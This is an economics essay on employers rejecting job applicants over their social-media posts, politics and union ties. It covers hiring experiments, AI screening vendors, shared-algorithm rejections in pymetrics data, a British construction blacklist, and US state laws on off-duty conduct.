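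In *Facebook profile picture appearance affects recruiters' first hiring decisions*, the economist Stijn Baert varied only the profile photograph. He sent pairs of applications to 1,056 vacancies in Flanders in 2013 and 2014. The photographs showed four young men whom 195 people had rated for attractiveness and apparent personality. For half of the vacancies, the photographs appeared only on Facebook. For those vacancies, the applicant with the best-rated photograph received an interview invitation 9.8 percent of the time, and the one with the worst-rated photograph 5.3 percent. After adjusting for differences between vacancies, Baert estimated the advantage at about 38 percent, with borderline statistical significance.

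For the other half of the vacancies, Baert put the photographs on the résumés, and for most of them the effect was about the same size. This again suggests that many employers looked. Baert also tested whether employers paid less attention to looks in occupations where workers were scarce, as they should if rejecting people costs more there. They did in the raw figures, but the difference was not statistically significant. Looks also did not matter more in jobs with a lot of customer contact, which is evidence against the idea that employers were only anticipating customers' tastes.

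### Party politics on the résumé

Most experiments on political discrimination in hiring put the applicant's politics on the résumé, where every employer can see it. According to the Polarization Research Lab, Gift and Gift sent 1,200 résumés to 400 job listings in two American counties, one mostly Republican and one mostly Democratic. Some résumés listed work on a presidential campaign. In the Republican county, employers responded to 19.7 percent of Republican résumés and 17.1 percent of those that showed no party. According to Acquisti and Fong, the evidence that employers preferred their own county's party is strong in the Republican county and weaker in the Democratic one.

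A much larger experiment in Sweden found a penalty for supporters of both political blocs. Sinclair and Granberg (2026), in *Political discrimination in hiring*, sent 11,461 applications after the 2022 election. Listing a political affiliation lowered the chance of a positive reply by about 2 percentage points, roughly the same as the gap between Black and white applicants at the 108 large American companies. On the right, the penalty came from affiliation with the populist Sweden Democrats and varied with how people voted locally. But Arab men did better if they listed an affiliation, perhaps because employers took it as a sign of integration.

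The penalty appeared in cities but not in rural areas. If competition for workers discouraged discrimination, we might expect the reverse, since cities have more employers. But a city employer may also have more applicants to choose from, and so lose less by rejecting one. A rural employer with few applicants may have to overlook their politics.

Someone who mentions a party on a résumé has chosen to tell the employer about it, and some employers may object to that choice more than to the party. In a Belgian experiment with invented résumés, Moens found no sign that recruiters' reactions to political engagement depended on the recruiters' own politics. The reactions were more negative for jobs that required more education. If employers object to applicants mentioning politics, résumé experiments could overstate how much an employer would penalize an applicant for an old post that was never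 meant for employers to read.

Kline and colleagues found no significant difference in contacts for applicants who listed a political club, although their experiment was far larger. J-PAL's *Characterizing Firm-Level Discrimination in the United States* also reports no significant difference for LGBTQ+ clubs, which matches Acquisti and Fong's result for the gay applicant. A college club is a milder signal than work on a campaign, and large companies with central personnel offices may care less about politics than a local owner. Opposite preferences at different companies could also cancel out, as they did for men and women. The null result makes it unlikely that big American employers in general avoid politically active people, but it is weak evidence about the owner of a single warehouse.

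### Dislike or mistaken beliefs

Employers' replies to résumés do not show why they prefer one party's supporters, so Abel, Robbett and Stone (2024) tested this with an online experiment in *Partisan Discrimination in Hiring*. They recruited 1,088 American Democrats and Republicans to act as employers of people who had transcribed grocery receipts. In each round, a participant had 100 cents and named the highest wage they would pay a worker, knowing the worker's party, age, sex, race and education. If a randomly drawn wage was lower than that, the participant paid it and received a bonus that depended on the worker's output. Participants who offered less to an equally productive supporter of the other party therefore gave up money on average, as in Becker's theory.

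Participants offered supporters of the other party 7.5 percent less than supporters of their own. Participants with hiring experience offered them 6.5 percent less. Supporters of each party believed that the other party's supporters were about 7 percentage points less productive. In fact, the Republican workers were slightly more productive than the Democrats, though the difference could be due to chance. Much of the discrimination therefore came from a mistaken belief, which an employer could correct by looking at workers' results.

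Participants who thought the two parties equally productive still offered opponents 3.5 percent less. On a wage of $30 an hour, that is $1.05 an hour, or $2,100 a year, which is about the size of the warehouse owner's distaste in the example where he buys a $4 check but not a $200 one. The comparison is rough because participants were risking less than a dollar and never had to meet the workers.

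Meeting applicants might strengthen an employer's distaste for them. In *Judging Job Applicants by Their Politics*, Sinclair, Nilsson and Agerström asked 973 employed Americans to judge applicants. A difference in politics had a small effect on how competent participants thought the applicant was, a moderate effect on their hiring judgments, and a large effect on how warm the applicant seemed and whether they wanted to work or socialize with that person.

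Political favoritism can cost firms money. Abel and colleagues describe research by Colonnelli and colleagues on Brazilian business owners and workers who belonged to political parties. Owners tended to employ members of their own party, promoted them more often and paid them more, even though these workers were less qualified. In a survey, 86 percent of owners said they learned a candidate's politics at some point during hiring. Lower wages may offset part of this cost, since Abel and colleagues also cite an American experiment in which people would work for less if the employer shared their party.

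### When the rejected applicant might join a union

An employer may reject a union supporter to protect profit, even if it doesn't dislike unions or doubt the applicant's work. One more supporter can make the staff more likely to win a raise. Suppose hiring a supporter adds one percentage point to the chance of a raise that would cost a warehouse $200,000 a year. The expected cost is $2,000 a year, far more than the $500 it takes to find someone else.

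For *Management Opposition, Strikes and Union Threat* (2025), Patrick Nüss sent 13,000 job applications in Germany, revealing union membership on the résumé and support for unions on social media. Callbacks were 15 percent lower for union members. The gap was widest at large firms and in industries with many union members, and there were some signs that it grew after intense strikes. An earlier version, Nuess (2023), found less discrimination in industries where few workers had collective agreements and attributed the pattern to employers' fear of unions.

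Competition would not punish this kind of screening as Becker described, because the employer gains from it. More competition for customers might reduce the extra profits a union could bargain for, but it would also leave the firm less able to afford a raise.

Kreisberg and Wilmers's *Blacklist or Short List*, the first American experiment of this kind, used applications for entry-level jobs. It found no discrimination against union supporters, however, according to Harvard Pop Center's *Novel audit study finds that employers did not discriminate against job applicants* (2021). Unions are weak in most American workplaces, so one supporter may pose little threat. An employer might react differently during a union campaign.

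### Does online content predict how people work?

Employers who reject applicants over their online profiles act on taste or error if the profiles don't predict performance, and they lose money by excluding those applicants, but competition may favor employers who search profiles that do predict it.

Baert cites research in which recruiters accurately assessed traits related to productivity from online profiles, and other work finding that profiles reflect people's real personalities rather than idealized ones. But a recruiter who judges personality correctly may still fail to predict performance in a particular job.

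Van Iddekinge and colleagues (2016), in *Social Media for Selection?*, tested the prediction directly. They had recruiters rate the saved Facebook profiles of college students applying for full-time jobs, and later followed the students into work. The correlations between these ratings and supervisors' ratings of job performance ranged from −0.13 to −0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If anything, students with higher ratings from recruiters performed slightly worse. The recruiters' ratings also did not predict who would leave the job, and they tended to favor women and white applicants.

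*What's on Job Seekers' Social Media Sites?* (Zhang et al., 2020) found that recruiters' opinions of applicants varied with details such as marital status and profanity. Training raters and giving them a more structured method did not improve their predictions of performance, although this part of the research followed only 81 people.

These studies are strong evidence against relying on a recruiter's impression of a profile, but they cannot rule out a small benefit from checking for a particular trait. A cheap check needs only a small benefit to pay for itself. We can calculate how small by replacing the owner's distaste with lost output in the earlier formula. If 10 percent of applicants have the trait, finding a replacement costs $500 and everyone earns the same wage, a $4 check pays for itself if people with the trait produce at least $600 a year less than others, which is 1 percent of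 a $60,000 salary. For a $200 check, the difference must be at least $2,778 a year.

Suppose the annual output of typical workers has a standard deviation of about $12,000. A $600 shortfall then corresponds to a correlation of about −0.015, and a study would need roughly 35,000 workers to detect it reliably. A warehouse with 100 employees could not detect it from its own records. Cheap checks may therefore spread or disappear for reasons largely unrelated to whether they work.

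An AI score based on thousands of posts might predict job performance better than a recruiter who glances at a page. To show this, a vendor would have to score applicants before they are hired, have employers hire without seeing the scores, and then compare the scores with the hires' performance. Showing that the software agrees with recruiters would not be enough, because Van Iddekinge and colleagues found that recruiters' ratings did not predict performance.

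Some employers also care more about avoiding a rare disaster than about average performance. In a 2019 article from SHRM, an American association for personnel managers, the employment lawyer Eric Meyer said he would not hire someone who had posted clearly racist remarks, because if that person later harassed a colleague, the company would struggle to defend having hired them. This is a reason to search for evidence of harassment, but not to reject people for ordinary political opinions.

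The same article describes a marketing company in Texas that publicly mocked an applicant for posting a photograph of herself in a bikini. The applicant complained on Twitter and received dozens of job offers. Other employers competed for her because the mockery was public. Most rejected applicants never learn why they were turned down, and rival employers don't find out that a good worker is available.

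### Applicants who hide their online lives

The evidence that people hide things from employers is weaker than the evidence that employers look them up online. *3 in 10 Pro-Palestine Student Activists Had a Job Offer Rescinded*, a poll by the education website Intelligent.com, found that 58 percent of the activists said they avoided mentioning their activism to protect their job prospects, and 28 percent said they had removed evidence of it from the internet. The answers are self-reported and concern an unusually controversial cause, so they are weak evidence about applicants in general.

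Many people already show strangers very little. Acquisti and Fong cite a 2012 study in which only 14 percent of Facebook users let the public see their posts and comments. Some of the others were probably hiding their posts from employers, but many may have been hiding them from relatives or former partners. Acquisti and Fong also cite research showing that some users wrongly believe they have restricted their profiles.

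Applicants who hide their profiles to avoid discrimination can be hurt in other ways. Acquisti and Fong imagine a Muslim applicant with many friends in his religious community and many professional contacts. If he removes his profile, employers may suspect that he has something to hide, and they can no longer see the professional contacts that would have impressed them. Baert also cites research suggesting that employers may penalize applicants with no online presence. None of the profile experiments measured how much hiding hurts applicants, because none compared applicants with a profile to otherwise identical applicants without one.

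### If every employer searched

In the profile experiments, people chose whether to look applicants up online, whereas software could check every applicant. If only the 29 percent of American employers who probably searched reacted to the applicant's religion, the national gap of 1.7 percentage points in invitation rates implies a gap of nearly 6 points among them. If all employers searched and reacted in the same way, the Muslim applicant's invitation rate would be about 7 percent, compared with 12.6 percent for the Christian.

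That projection could be much too high. The national gap may be due to chance, and employers who search may care more about what they find than those who don't. It could also be too low, because a human searcher misses things that software would find, as the French layout change suggests.

Counting callbacks also leaves out later decisions, so these results would miss an employer who looks up only finalists online, after the interviews. Braun and colleagues point out that an applicant who misses out on an interview loses a job only if the interview would have led to an offer, but they also cite research that found wider gaps between majority and minority applicants in job offers than in callbacks.

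The experiments provide even less evidence about competition. Baert's comparison of occupations and Sinclair and Granberg's comparison of cities with rural areas relate to how easily employers can find workers, but neither measured how many local employers would hire applicants whom others rejected. None of the profile experiments followed employers afterward to see whether those who rejected the Muslim or Moroccan applicant earned less than their rivals.

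## What deployed AI screening costs, finds and shares

In the profile experiments, the employers who looked applicants up probably did so themselves, with a search engine. An employer can instead buy a report from a company whose software finds an applicant's public accounts, scans the posts and pictures, and flags anything the employer might object to. Fama and Ferretly, two American companies, sell such reports.

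### What the vendors look for

Ferretly's *Behavioral Attributes*, a help page for customers, defines thirteen kinds of content that the software can flag. Some, such as threats or abuse of a racial or religious group, might warn of trouble at work. Others cover ordinary private life. The "Politics/Government" category includes posts about politicians and about policies on subjects such as abortion, immigration and the environment. "Drug/Alcohol Mention" includes statements about drug use and makes no exception for legal drugs, so a post about smoking cannabis outside work could be flagged even where cannabis is legal. Customers can also add up to 500 keywords of their own, which could in principle include the name of a union or political party.

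According to Ferretly's *Reframing Background Checks with Behavioral Analysis*, the company dropped its separate category for extremism and terrorism and moved some of that content into its politics category. An employer that wants to know about terrorist sympathies may therefore also receive an applicant's opinions on immigration.

Other vendors have set different limits on what they report. Rogers, in *Social Media Screening*, explained that a firm called Social Intelligence looked for sexually explicit, racist or intolerant, illegal, and violent content. It flagged a political opinion only if the post also contained one of these. Fama has since bought Social Intelligence, according to the CFPB's *Fama Technologies*, an entry in the US consumer finance regulator's list of reporting companies. In its sales material *Why Employers Use Social Media Background Checks When Hiring*, Fama tells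 employers that, beyond revealing misconduct, online behavior helps show whether a candidate's values, tone and interests fit the company. An employer could use this information to reject people it merely dislikes.

Social Intelligence and Ferretly say they leave out traits that American discrimination law protects. Ferretly promises in *FCRA-Compliant Social Media Screening* to remove them automatically. If this works, a manager who reads a report instead of browsing Facebook would not learn that an applicant is Muslim, and buying reports could reduce religious discrimination. The removal would not protect applicants who drink or, in most places, those who campaign for a political party. Some flagged posts may also hint at what the vendor removed, since opinions on abortion are often linked to religious belief.

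Ferretly's customers can switch off the mode designed for the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), the US law on background reports. Ferretly's *FCRA Settings* gives hiring outside the United States as an example of when to do this. With the mode off, customers can search further back in time. Ferretly also reserves its personality scores and its ratings of the mood of a person's posts for uses the law does not cover.

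### Prices and scale

Ferretly's *Compare Social Media Screening Solutions* advertises social media screening reports from $29 each, with no minimum order. Its competitor Fama charges $35 or more plus a setup fee, according to Ferretly's figures from April 2026. These prices are close to the $29.99 that Sacra's *Checkr Per-Report Usage Pricing* lists for an ordinary background check from Checkr, a large American provider.

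AI screening costs much less than manual screening. Ferretly estimates that the work takes someone two to four hours at $50 an hour or more, or at least $100 to $200. The estimate is believable if that person reads years of posts, though Ferretly has an interest in making manual screening look expensive.

The $4 check in the earlier examples is therefore cheaper than what these vendors advertise. If one applicant in ten has the trait and the replacement cost is $500, the threshold formula implies that an employer will screen at $29 if its distaste is worth more than $878 per hire, compared with $600 at $4 and $2,778 at $200. If only one applicant in a hundred has the trait, the threshold at $29 is $3,434. Current prices are low enough for a mildly prejudiced employer to look for cannabis users, but probably not for members of a small sect, unless the employer was going to buy the report anyway.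 An employer that has paid for a report to look for threats can also learn about an applicant's politics from it at no extra cost.

Most reports find nothing that the vendor considers serious. Fama (2026) announced that 6.45 percent of its screenings in 2025 revealed signs of misconduct, a third more than the year before. At $35 a report, an employer pays about $540 for each applicant flagged. Whether that is good value depends on how many flagged applicants would have caused trouble at work, which the flag rate does not measure.

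Fama says it has produced over 45 million reports and has more than 3,600 customers, according to a July 2026 Cyprus Mail summary of a *Wall Street Journal* article. Ferretly claims more than 1,000 customers, reportedly including Deloitte and the advertising agency BBDO. Both companies' figures are self-reported, and Fama's count includes reports on people who already have jobs as well as applicants.

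Employers used to reserve such detailed searches mainly for executives, whose behavior could embarrass the company. The Cyprus Mail reports that cheaper technology has extended them to jobs dealing with customers and, at some businesses, to much lower-level jobs. Pete Newsome, president of the staffing firm 4 Corner Resources, writes that two years ago employers almost never raised an applicant's online presence except when hiring executives, but now do so routinely, even for warehouse and call-center jobs. This is one recruiter's impression, but it suggests that the earlier example of the warehouse owner is no longer far-fetched.

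Newsome says employers have many qualified applicants for each opening, so they use character to choose among them. An employer with that many applicants loses little by rejecting one. But according to the same article, there are few layoffs, and employers have to compete for good candidates who already have jobs. If so, employers may have many qualified applicants only for some kinds of work.

Nobody seems to have a reliable recent figure for how many employers look up applicants online. Many articles give 70 percent, and Fisher Phillips' *Employers Turn to AI to Screen Candidates’ Social Media* (2026), a law firm's guide, still gives roughly that figure, which comes from a 2018 survey by the jobs website CareerBuilder. Fama now says over 75 percent but names no source. *HR Weeds Out Applicants Through Public Social Searches* (Maurer, 2016) describes an older survey in which 43 percent of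 personnel managers said they searched for applicants online, up from 33 percent in 2013. These surveys also count managers who type a name into Google, so they are weak evidence of how many employers buy AI reports.

### Whose account is it?

The software has to find the right accounts before it can assess an applicant's posts. According to the Cyprus Mail, Ferretly generally alerts an employer when it is at least 70 percent confident that the material belongs to the applicant. Newsome infers from this that roughly three in ten flags could concern the wrong person.

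That would follow only if every match scored exactly 70 percent and the score were an accurate probability. If the score is accurate, most matches probably score above the 70 percent minimum, and fewer than three in ten are wrong. But Ferretly calculates the score by adding up weights for matching details. For example, a name that appears fewer than five times in a platform's search results has a weight of 50 percent. Because the score is a sum of weights, the share of correct matches among those scoring 70 percent could be higher or lower than seven in ten.

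Ferretly automatically attaches an account to an applicant when the match is high-confidence, and leaves weaker matches for the customer to accept or reject. Customers can also pay for an analyst to check the accounts. An employer in a hurry may skip both precautions, particularly if it has plenty of other applicants.

Suppose one report in ten contains a stranger's account, and strangers post objectionable things as often as applicants do. One flag in ten would then be based on a stranger's posts. A wrongly flagged applicant cannot avoid rejection by deleting the posts or giving up the habit that was flagged, because both are someone else's. An employer could recover some good workers by checking whose accounts were flagged, but this is worthwhile only if a few minutes of checking costs less than moving on to the next applicant.

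Even when the software finds the right account, it can misread jokes, irony, and passages that someone quotes to criticize them. Fama advertises trained analysts who can recognize parody and sarcasm. Analysts add to the cost of a report, so a vendor that competes on price has a reason to use fewer of them.

Applicants who respond by removing themselves from the internet may still draw scrutiny. RefAssured, a company that verifies applicants, is building software to flag people whose online presence looks unusually thin, partly because fake applicants have become common. Its marketing chief told the *Wall Street Journal* that if someone clearly once had an online presence and now has none, "that would invite inquiry". This makes hiding riskier and would lead some people to keep a public account with nothing controversial on it.

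Some employers also pay for continuous monitoring of their staff. Acting on distaste hurts an employer more here than in hiring, because dismissing an experienced worker over a post means losing someone it has already trained and knows to be good. Employers have no such experience with applicants, so applicants' posts may carry more weight.

### What researchers can do for a few dollars

AI can identify people from accounts that don't show their names. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, then asked an AI agent to work out who each person was. It correctly identified 226 of them (67 percent) and named the wrong person 25 times, so 90 percent of the names it gave were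 right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

Lermen and colleagues point out that these people were much easier to identify than most, because someone who links an account to a public résumé has made little effort to stay anonymous. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, the agent identified 25 to 52 percent of them, and 72 to 90 percent of the names it gave were right. The researchers also tested the agent on 33 scientists whose interviews the AI company Anthropic had published with identifying details partly removed. The agent appeared to identify nine correctly and two wrongly, though the researchers had to judge these matches by hand.

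The agent started with an account and looked for its owner, so the result does not mean that an employer can find any applicant's secret account for $4. An employer starts with an applicant and doesn't know which accounts to examine, or whether any exist. If it had to identify the owners of 10,000 accounts on a forum to find one applicant, it would spend up to $40,000. No warehouse would pay that to fill one job, but a vendor with 3,600 customers could recover the cost by charging each of them about $11.

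That calculation shows why it is cheaper to collect this kind of information once and sell it many times, but neither Fama nor Ferretly is known to do so. Vendors do link some accounts that people keep under other names, using repeated usernames, photographs and biographical details. According to 4 Corner Resources, Ferretly can match the photograph on an anonymous account on OnlyFans, a site known for adult content, to a picture of the same person elsewhere. But neither the vendors' prices nor the researchers' results show how often commercial reports find such accounts.

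### When the rival uses the same vendor

In Becker's model, a prejudiced employer loses money because a rival hires the good worker it turned away. This happens only if the rival judges the worker independently. If both employers buy the same vendor's recommendation, the rival gets the same advice to reject the worker, and may follow it without sharing the prejudice or knowing about it.

In the earlier example, a town has 1,000 jobs and 1,000 workers, 100 of whom have a hidden trait. Employers with 300 of the jobs dislike the trait. On their own, they do little harm, because the other 700 jobs are open to everyone. But if a vendor adds the trait to its risk score to please these employers, and employers with another 650 jobs use the same score because they want reliable workers, only 50 jobs remain open to the 100 people with the trait. They are then shut out of 95 percent of the jobs, although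 prejudiced employers control only 30 percent.

A tolerant employer could profit by ignoring the score and hiring these people, especially since workers whom most employers reject may accept lower pay. But it has to know that the score is wrong. It can see this if the vendor shows it the posts and the only objection to an applicant is a political opinion. With only a number or a recommendation, it cannot tell an applicant marked down for political opinions from one marked down for threatening colleagues.

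Ferretly's reports include the flagged posts, and customers choose which categories to screen, so a tolerant employer can leave politics out. Other products explain less. A lawsuit accuses the vendor Eightfold AI of secretly scoring applicants with scraped personal data before any person sees their applications, according to The Daily Dot's *Lawsuit Claims Eightfold AI Scored Job Applicants Using Billions of Data Points* (2026). If employers rely on such scores, rejected applicants may not know what to correct, and a rival employer may be unable to tell which factors to ignore.

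According to the CFPB's *Ferretly*, the company has no file on someone until a customer orders one, so it does not keep a standing list of unacceptable people either. Still, two employers that order reports on the same person will receive results from the same software and database of more than a billion profiles. They may not realize this, because Ferretly also offers its service through other background-check companies.

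### Four million applications through one vendor

The best evidence on shared screening comes from Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. They obtained the records of pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The records cover about 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions from 3.4 million people. Because pymetrics gave each applicant an ID number, the researchers could see what happened when the same person applied to different employers.

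Pymetrics had applicants play short online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and trust. It did not search their private lives. For each client, it collected game results from at least 50 people already doing the job and trained software to tell them apart from other people in its database. The software then recommended or rejected each applicant. On average, it rejected 42 percent, and employers were unlikely to consider them further.

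An applicant played the games at most once every 330 days, and pymetrics reused the results for any other job the person applied for in that time. Two employers could therefore receive different recommendations about the same person only if their models weighed the results differently. But Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models that more than one company used, though few people applied to two companies with the same model.

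Among people who applied for four positions, the software rejected 10 percent from all four. If each position had rejected 42 percent of applicants at random, about 3 percent would have been rejected from all four. Among people who applied for ten, it rejected 4 percent from all ten, compared with about one in 6,000 under random rejection. These comparisons are rough because rejection rates varied by position. When the researchers used each position's own rate, they still found more people rejected from every position they applied for than chance would produce, whatever the number of applications.

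The 4 percent figure represents only about 21 people, because only 522 people applied for exactly ten positions. The result for four applications is more reliable because it comes from nearly 36,000 people. About 84 percent of applicants applied for only one position that used pymetrics, so in these records the same vendor could not have screened them twice. They may also have applied to employers that used other methods.

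To see what would have happened if people had applied more widely, the researchers then had pymetrics run 495 of its models on a random sample of applicants, and obtained results for 939 people. Every one of them received recommendations from at least 52 models, or 11 percent. Someone with that lowest success rate who applied for ten randomly chosen positions would still have about a one-in-three chance of being rejected for all ten.

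Nobody applies for every job, so the researchers also limited each person to positions that similar applicants had applied for. People needed to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1 percent, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent. In terms of Black's search model, the shared vendor raised search costs, which gives even unprejudiced employers more power over pay. Recommended applicants also still had to persuade the employer.

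Pymetrics' software did not shut anyone in the sample out of every job, because the company trained it separately for different employers. A person who resembled few of a bank's analysts might resemble many of a manufacturer's. In the example town, by contrast, every employer uses the same score for a worker. Shared screening is more harmful when a vendor applies one standard for all its customers than when it uses a different one for each.

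Rejections based on reports of private conduct could cluster even more. Ferretly uses the same definition of political content for every customer, so a post that counts as political for one probably counts as political for the next. But a customer who sees the post can decide that it doesn't matter, which an employer with only a score from a set of games cannot easily do. The pymetrics results therefore show that rejections can cluster when employers share a vendor, but not how much they would cluster for off-duty conduct.

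A simpler explanation for some of the clustering is that people who would be bad at most jobs get many rejections even from employers who judge independently. Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of how good applicants were, so they could not tell how many of the people rejected everywhere were good workers, the only ones who would be a bargain for a rival employer.

In the same records, racial gaps were larger in some positions than in the overall figures. Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3 percent of white applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants. The Black rate was about nine-tenths of the white rate, and American regulators usually start to worry when one group's rate is less than four-fifths of another's. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, Black applicants fell below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate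 by a statistically reliable margin in 10.6 percent of positions. Those positions received about a quarter of the applications from Black applicants. The games contained no information about race, and pymetrics had tried to remove racial differences. A vendor can thus spread a disadvantage to many employers even if none of them wants it.

### Rejections at 108 large employers

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues examined Kline and colleagues' experiment at 108 large companies, which used a mixture of people and software to choose whom to contact. The number of fictitious applicants who heard from no company was close to what independent decisions would produce. Of those who applied to two companies, for example, 58.2 percent heard from neither, compared with the 57.7 percent expected by chance.

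This comparison between employers that share a vendor and employers that don't is limited because the two sets of applicants were very different. Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to be about equally attractive. Real applicants vary much more, and strong ones do well with many employers even if those employers don't share a vendor. To find repeat applicants in the experiment, Bommasani and colleagues also had to treat separate résumés as one person if they matched on details such as first name, sex and age group. The comparison is consistent with shared software causing rejections to cluster, but it does not show how much of the clustering the software caused.

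Of the 108 companies in the experiment, 83 used an outside platform to run their hiring websites. If these platforms filtered out Black applicants, companies on the same platform should have had similar racial gaps. Kline and colleagues reported that platforms explained only 0.1 percent of the variation in these gaps between companies, and concluded that the platforms were not an important cause.

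That percentage appears to contain a misplaced decimal point. The share of variation that platforms explain is the square of one standard deviation divided by another. Their results give a standard deviation of 0.0059 between platforms and about 0.0185 between companies, so the calculation should be:

(0.0059 / 0.0185)² ≈ 0.10

The published calculation instead divides 0.006 by 0.185. For industries, Kline and colleagues multiplied both numbers by ten, which doesn't change the answer, but for platforms they multiplied only the second. The correct share is about 10 percent, a hundred times the printed figure.

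Platforms still explain much less than industry does, at 10 percent compared with 58 percent by the same method. The platform estimate is also imprecise, and within two standard errors it could be close to zero or as high as a third. Part of it could reflect industry, because companies in the same industry may choose the same platform. A platform that hosts a website also doesn't necessarily decide whom to reject. The corrected figure doesn't show that shared technology caused discrimination, but the experiment is no longer strong evidence that it played almost no part.

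### Why employers choose the same software

If shared software rejects good workers, an employer could gain by screening applicants another way and hiring them. An example shows when it would. Two warehouses each have one vacancy, and the same people apply to both. One applicant is excellent and would produce $10,000 a year more than the others for the same pay. The warehouses hire in random order. A manager who interviews everyone identifies the excellent applicant half the time. Software identifies that person 70 percent of the time and otherwise rejects them. Managers make mistakes independently, but two copies of the software always make the same mistake.

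The table gives a warehouse's chance of hiring the excellent applicant.

| | Rival uses a manager | Rival uses the software |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse uses a manager | 37.5 percent | 32.5 percent |
| Warehouse uses the software | 52.5 percent | 35 percent |

Each warehouse does better with the software, whatever its rival does. But when both use it, each has a 35 percent chance of hiring the excellent applicant, compared with 37.5 percent if both had kept their managers. The applicant's chance of getting either job also falls, from 75 to 70 percent, because a second manager might accept someone the first rejected, but the same software would reject them again. The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved a more general version of this result in *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (2021).

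With these numbers, competition ends this arrangement only if the software recognizes the excellent applicant less than two-thirds of the time, because a warehouse then gains by returning to interviews by its manager. Suppose the software would recognize the excellent applicant 80 percent of the time if it ignored politics. It could reject excellent applicants over their politics until that rate fell to 67 percent, and neither warehouse would gain by returning to interviews.

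The software's low price widens this margin. Suppose the software is right only 60 percent of the time. If both warehouses use it, each has a 30 percent chance of hiring the excellent applicant. A warehouse that goes back to having its manager choose raises its chance to 35 percent, which is worth $500 a year on average. But if interviews cost $600 more than the software and the job lasts a year, the warehouse will keep the software. Employers may therefore keep using cheap screening even when they know it makes worse choices than their managers.

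A vendor could still win these customers by selling software that ignored politics, but it would have to convince them that its software picked better applicants, which few employers could check from their own records. Vendors may find it easier to compete on price, speed and the number of things they flag, which customers can see for themselves.

### A blacklist in British construction

Employers shared information about workers' private conduct long before AI. From 1993 to 2009, a British organization called the Consulting Association kept a secret list of construction workers. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, raided it in 2009 and found files on 3,213 people. Many entries concerned union activity, complaints about safety, or politics. More than 40 construction companies had used the list. They paid £3,000 a year to belong and £2.20 for each name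 they checked, and they supplied much of the information themselves.

A company that checked 10,000 names a year would have paid £25,000, or £2.50 a name. Checks in the 1990s were almost as cheap as the $4 check in the earlier examples because the members pooled what they knew. But the list covered only people whom someone had already reported. Software that reads public posts can report on nearly any applicant who has posted online, including those who have never worked in the industry.

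The blacklist lasted about 16 years, until a regulator closed it. Construction has many employers, so the theory suggests that companies outside the list should have hired the blacklisted workers and put pressure on its members. But the number of companies may overstate workers' choices. On a large site, a main contractor can keep out an electrician whom a subcontractor wants to hire, so a few dozen large firms can control access to many more jobs than their own.

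The members may also have gained from the list, since keeping out union supporters can help an employer avoid strikes and pay rises. Competition for contracts would then have encouraged the blacklist, because a company with those savings could bid less for work. The same applies to workers who complain about safety, if fixing the problem costs the company more than replacing them.

That the list lasted so long is therefore not clear evidence that employers can afford to act on pure dislike. It does show that having many firms in a market doesn't protect workers when the firms share information and each expects to profit from it. Blacklisted workers later described long periods without construction work, but their accounts don't show how many others found jobs with companies that didn't use the list, or whether those companies paid them less.

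## How the law changes the price of rejecting people for private conduct

A law against rejecting people for their private conduct makes doing so more expensive, by an amount that depends on the size of the penalty and the chance of having to pay it. The regulator closed the construction blacklist under data protection law, and a court then fined the man who ran the list £5,000. Two member companies paid him more than that in annual fees.

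### Adding a lawsuit to the owner's calculation

Let q be the chance that rejecting an applicant ends in a penalty, and L the size of that penalty. In the earlier model of screening, each rejection cost r, the expense of finding someone else. Now it costs r + qL, so screening is worth doing only if d is greater than:

(c + (r + qL)s) / (s(1 − s))

Suppose one rejected applicant in ten finds out why, one in ten of those sues, and half of those who sue win a year's pay of $60,000. Then q, the chance that a rejection leads to an award, is 0.5 percent, and the law adds $300 to the expected cost of each rejection. With a $4 check, a $500 replacement cost and a trait that 10 percent of applicants have, the distaste needed to make screening worthwhile rises from $600 to $933. Employers with a distaste between those figures stop screening. The warehouse owner, with a d of $2,000, keeps screening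 because it now costs $93 per hire and avoids an expected $200 of distaste.

The law would have to add $1,260 to the cost of each rejection to stop this owner. With the same damages, it would do so if about four in ten rejected applicants learned why they were rejected, instead of one in ten.

Few rejected applicants learn why. American employers generally don't have to explain a rejection, and many never reply. An employee fired the day after attending a political rally can see the connection and may have colleagues who heard the manager complain. An applicant rejected for attending the same rally hears nothing, and neither do most applicants whom nobody has looked up. Erin Kistler, who is suing the screening company Eightfold AI, told the *New York Times* that "they're not giving me any feedback, so I can't address the issues", a remark the National Law Review reprinted.

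### Three states with broad laws

New York, North Dakota and Colorado all have statutes that protect lawful conduct outside work, but Colorado's does not protect applicants.

New York's Labor Law bars employers from refusing to hire someone for belonging to a union. It also protects certain political activities, legal recreation, and the legal use of products such as alcohol, tobacco and cannabis, when they take place off the premises and outside working hours. The text, in the New York State Senate's *Discrimination against the engagement in certain activities*, defines political activities as running for office, campaigning for a candidate, and raising funds for a candidate, party or political group. The warehouse owner therefore could not lawfully reject an applicant for canvassing for a candidate. A post attacking immigration policy does not fit that definition, and it is doubtful whether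 it counts as recreation. A New York appeals court held in 1995 that dating a colleague did not count as recreation.

The exceptions are fairly generous. An employer may act on a material conflict with its business interests, and does not break the law if it believes that an established workplace drug or alcohol policy allows its action. It may also reject cannabis users if hiring them would make it lose a federal contract. The state can seek a penalty of $300 for a first violation and $500 for each later one. Even if New York caught the warehouse owner every time, $500 per rejection would not stop the screening. The threat to the owner comes from rejected applicants, who can sue for damages.

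North Dakota protects lawful off-duty activity much as it protects race or religion. The North Dakota Legislature's *Human Rights* chapter bars any employer with at least one employee from refusing to hire someone over such activity, and it bans job advertisements that tell people with a lawful pastime not to apply. Its wording covers political posts as well as campaigning, but not recreational cannabis, which is illegal there. An employer may still reject someone whose activity directly conflicts with its essential business interests or with a genuine requirement of the job.

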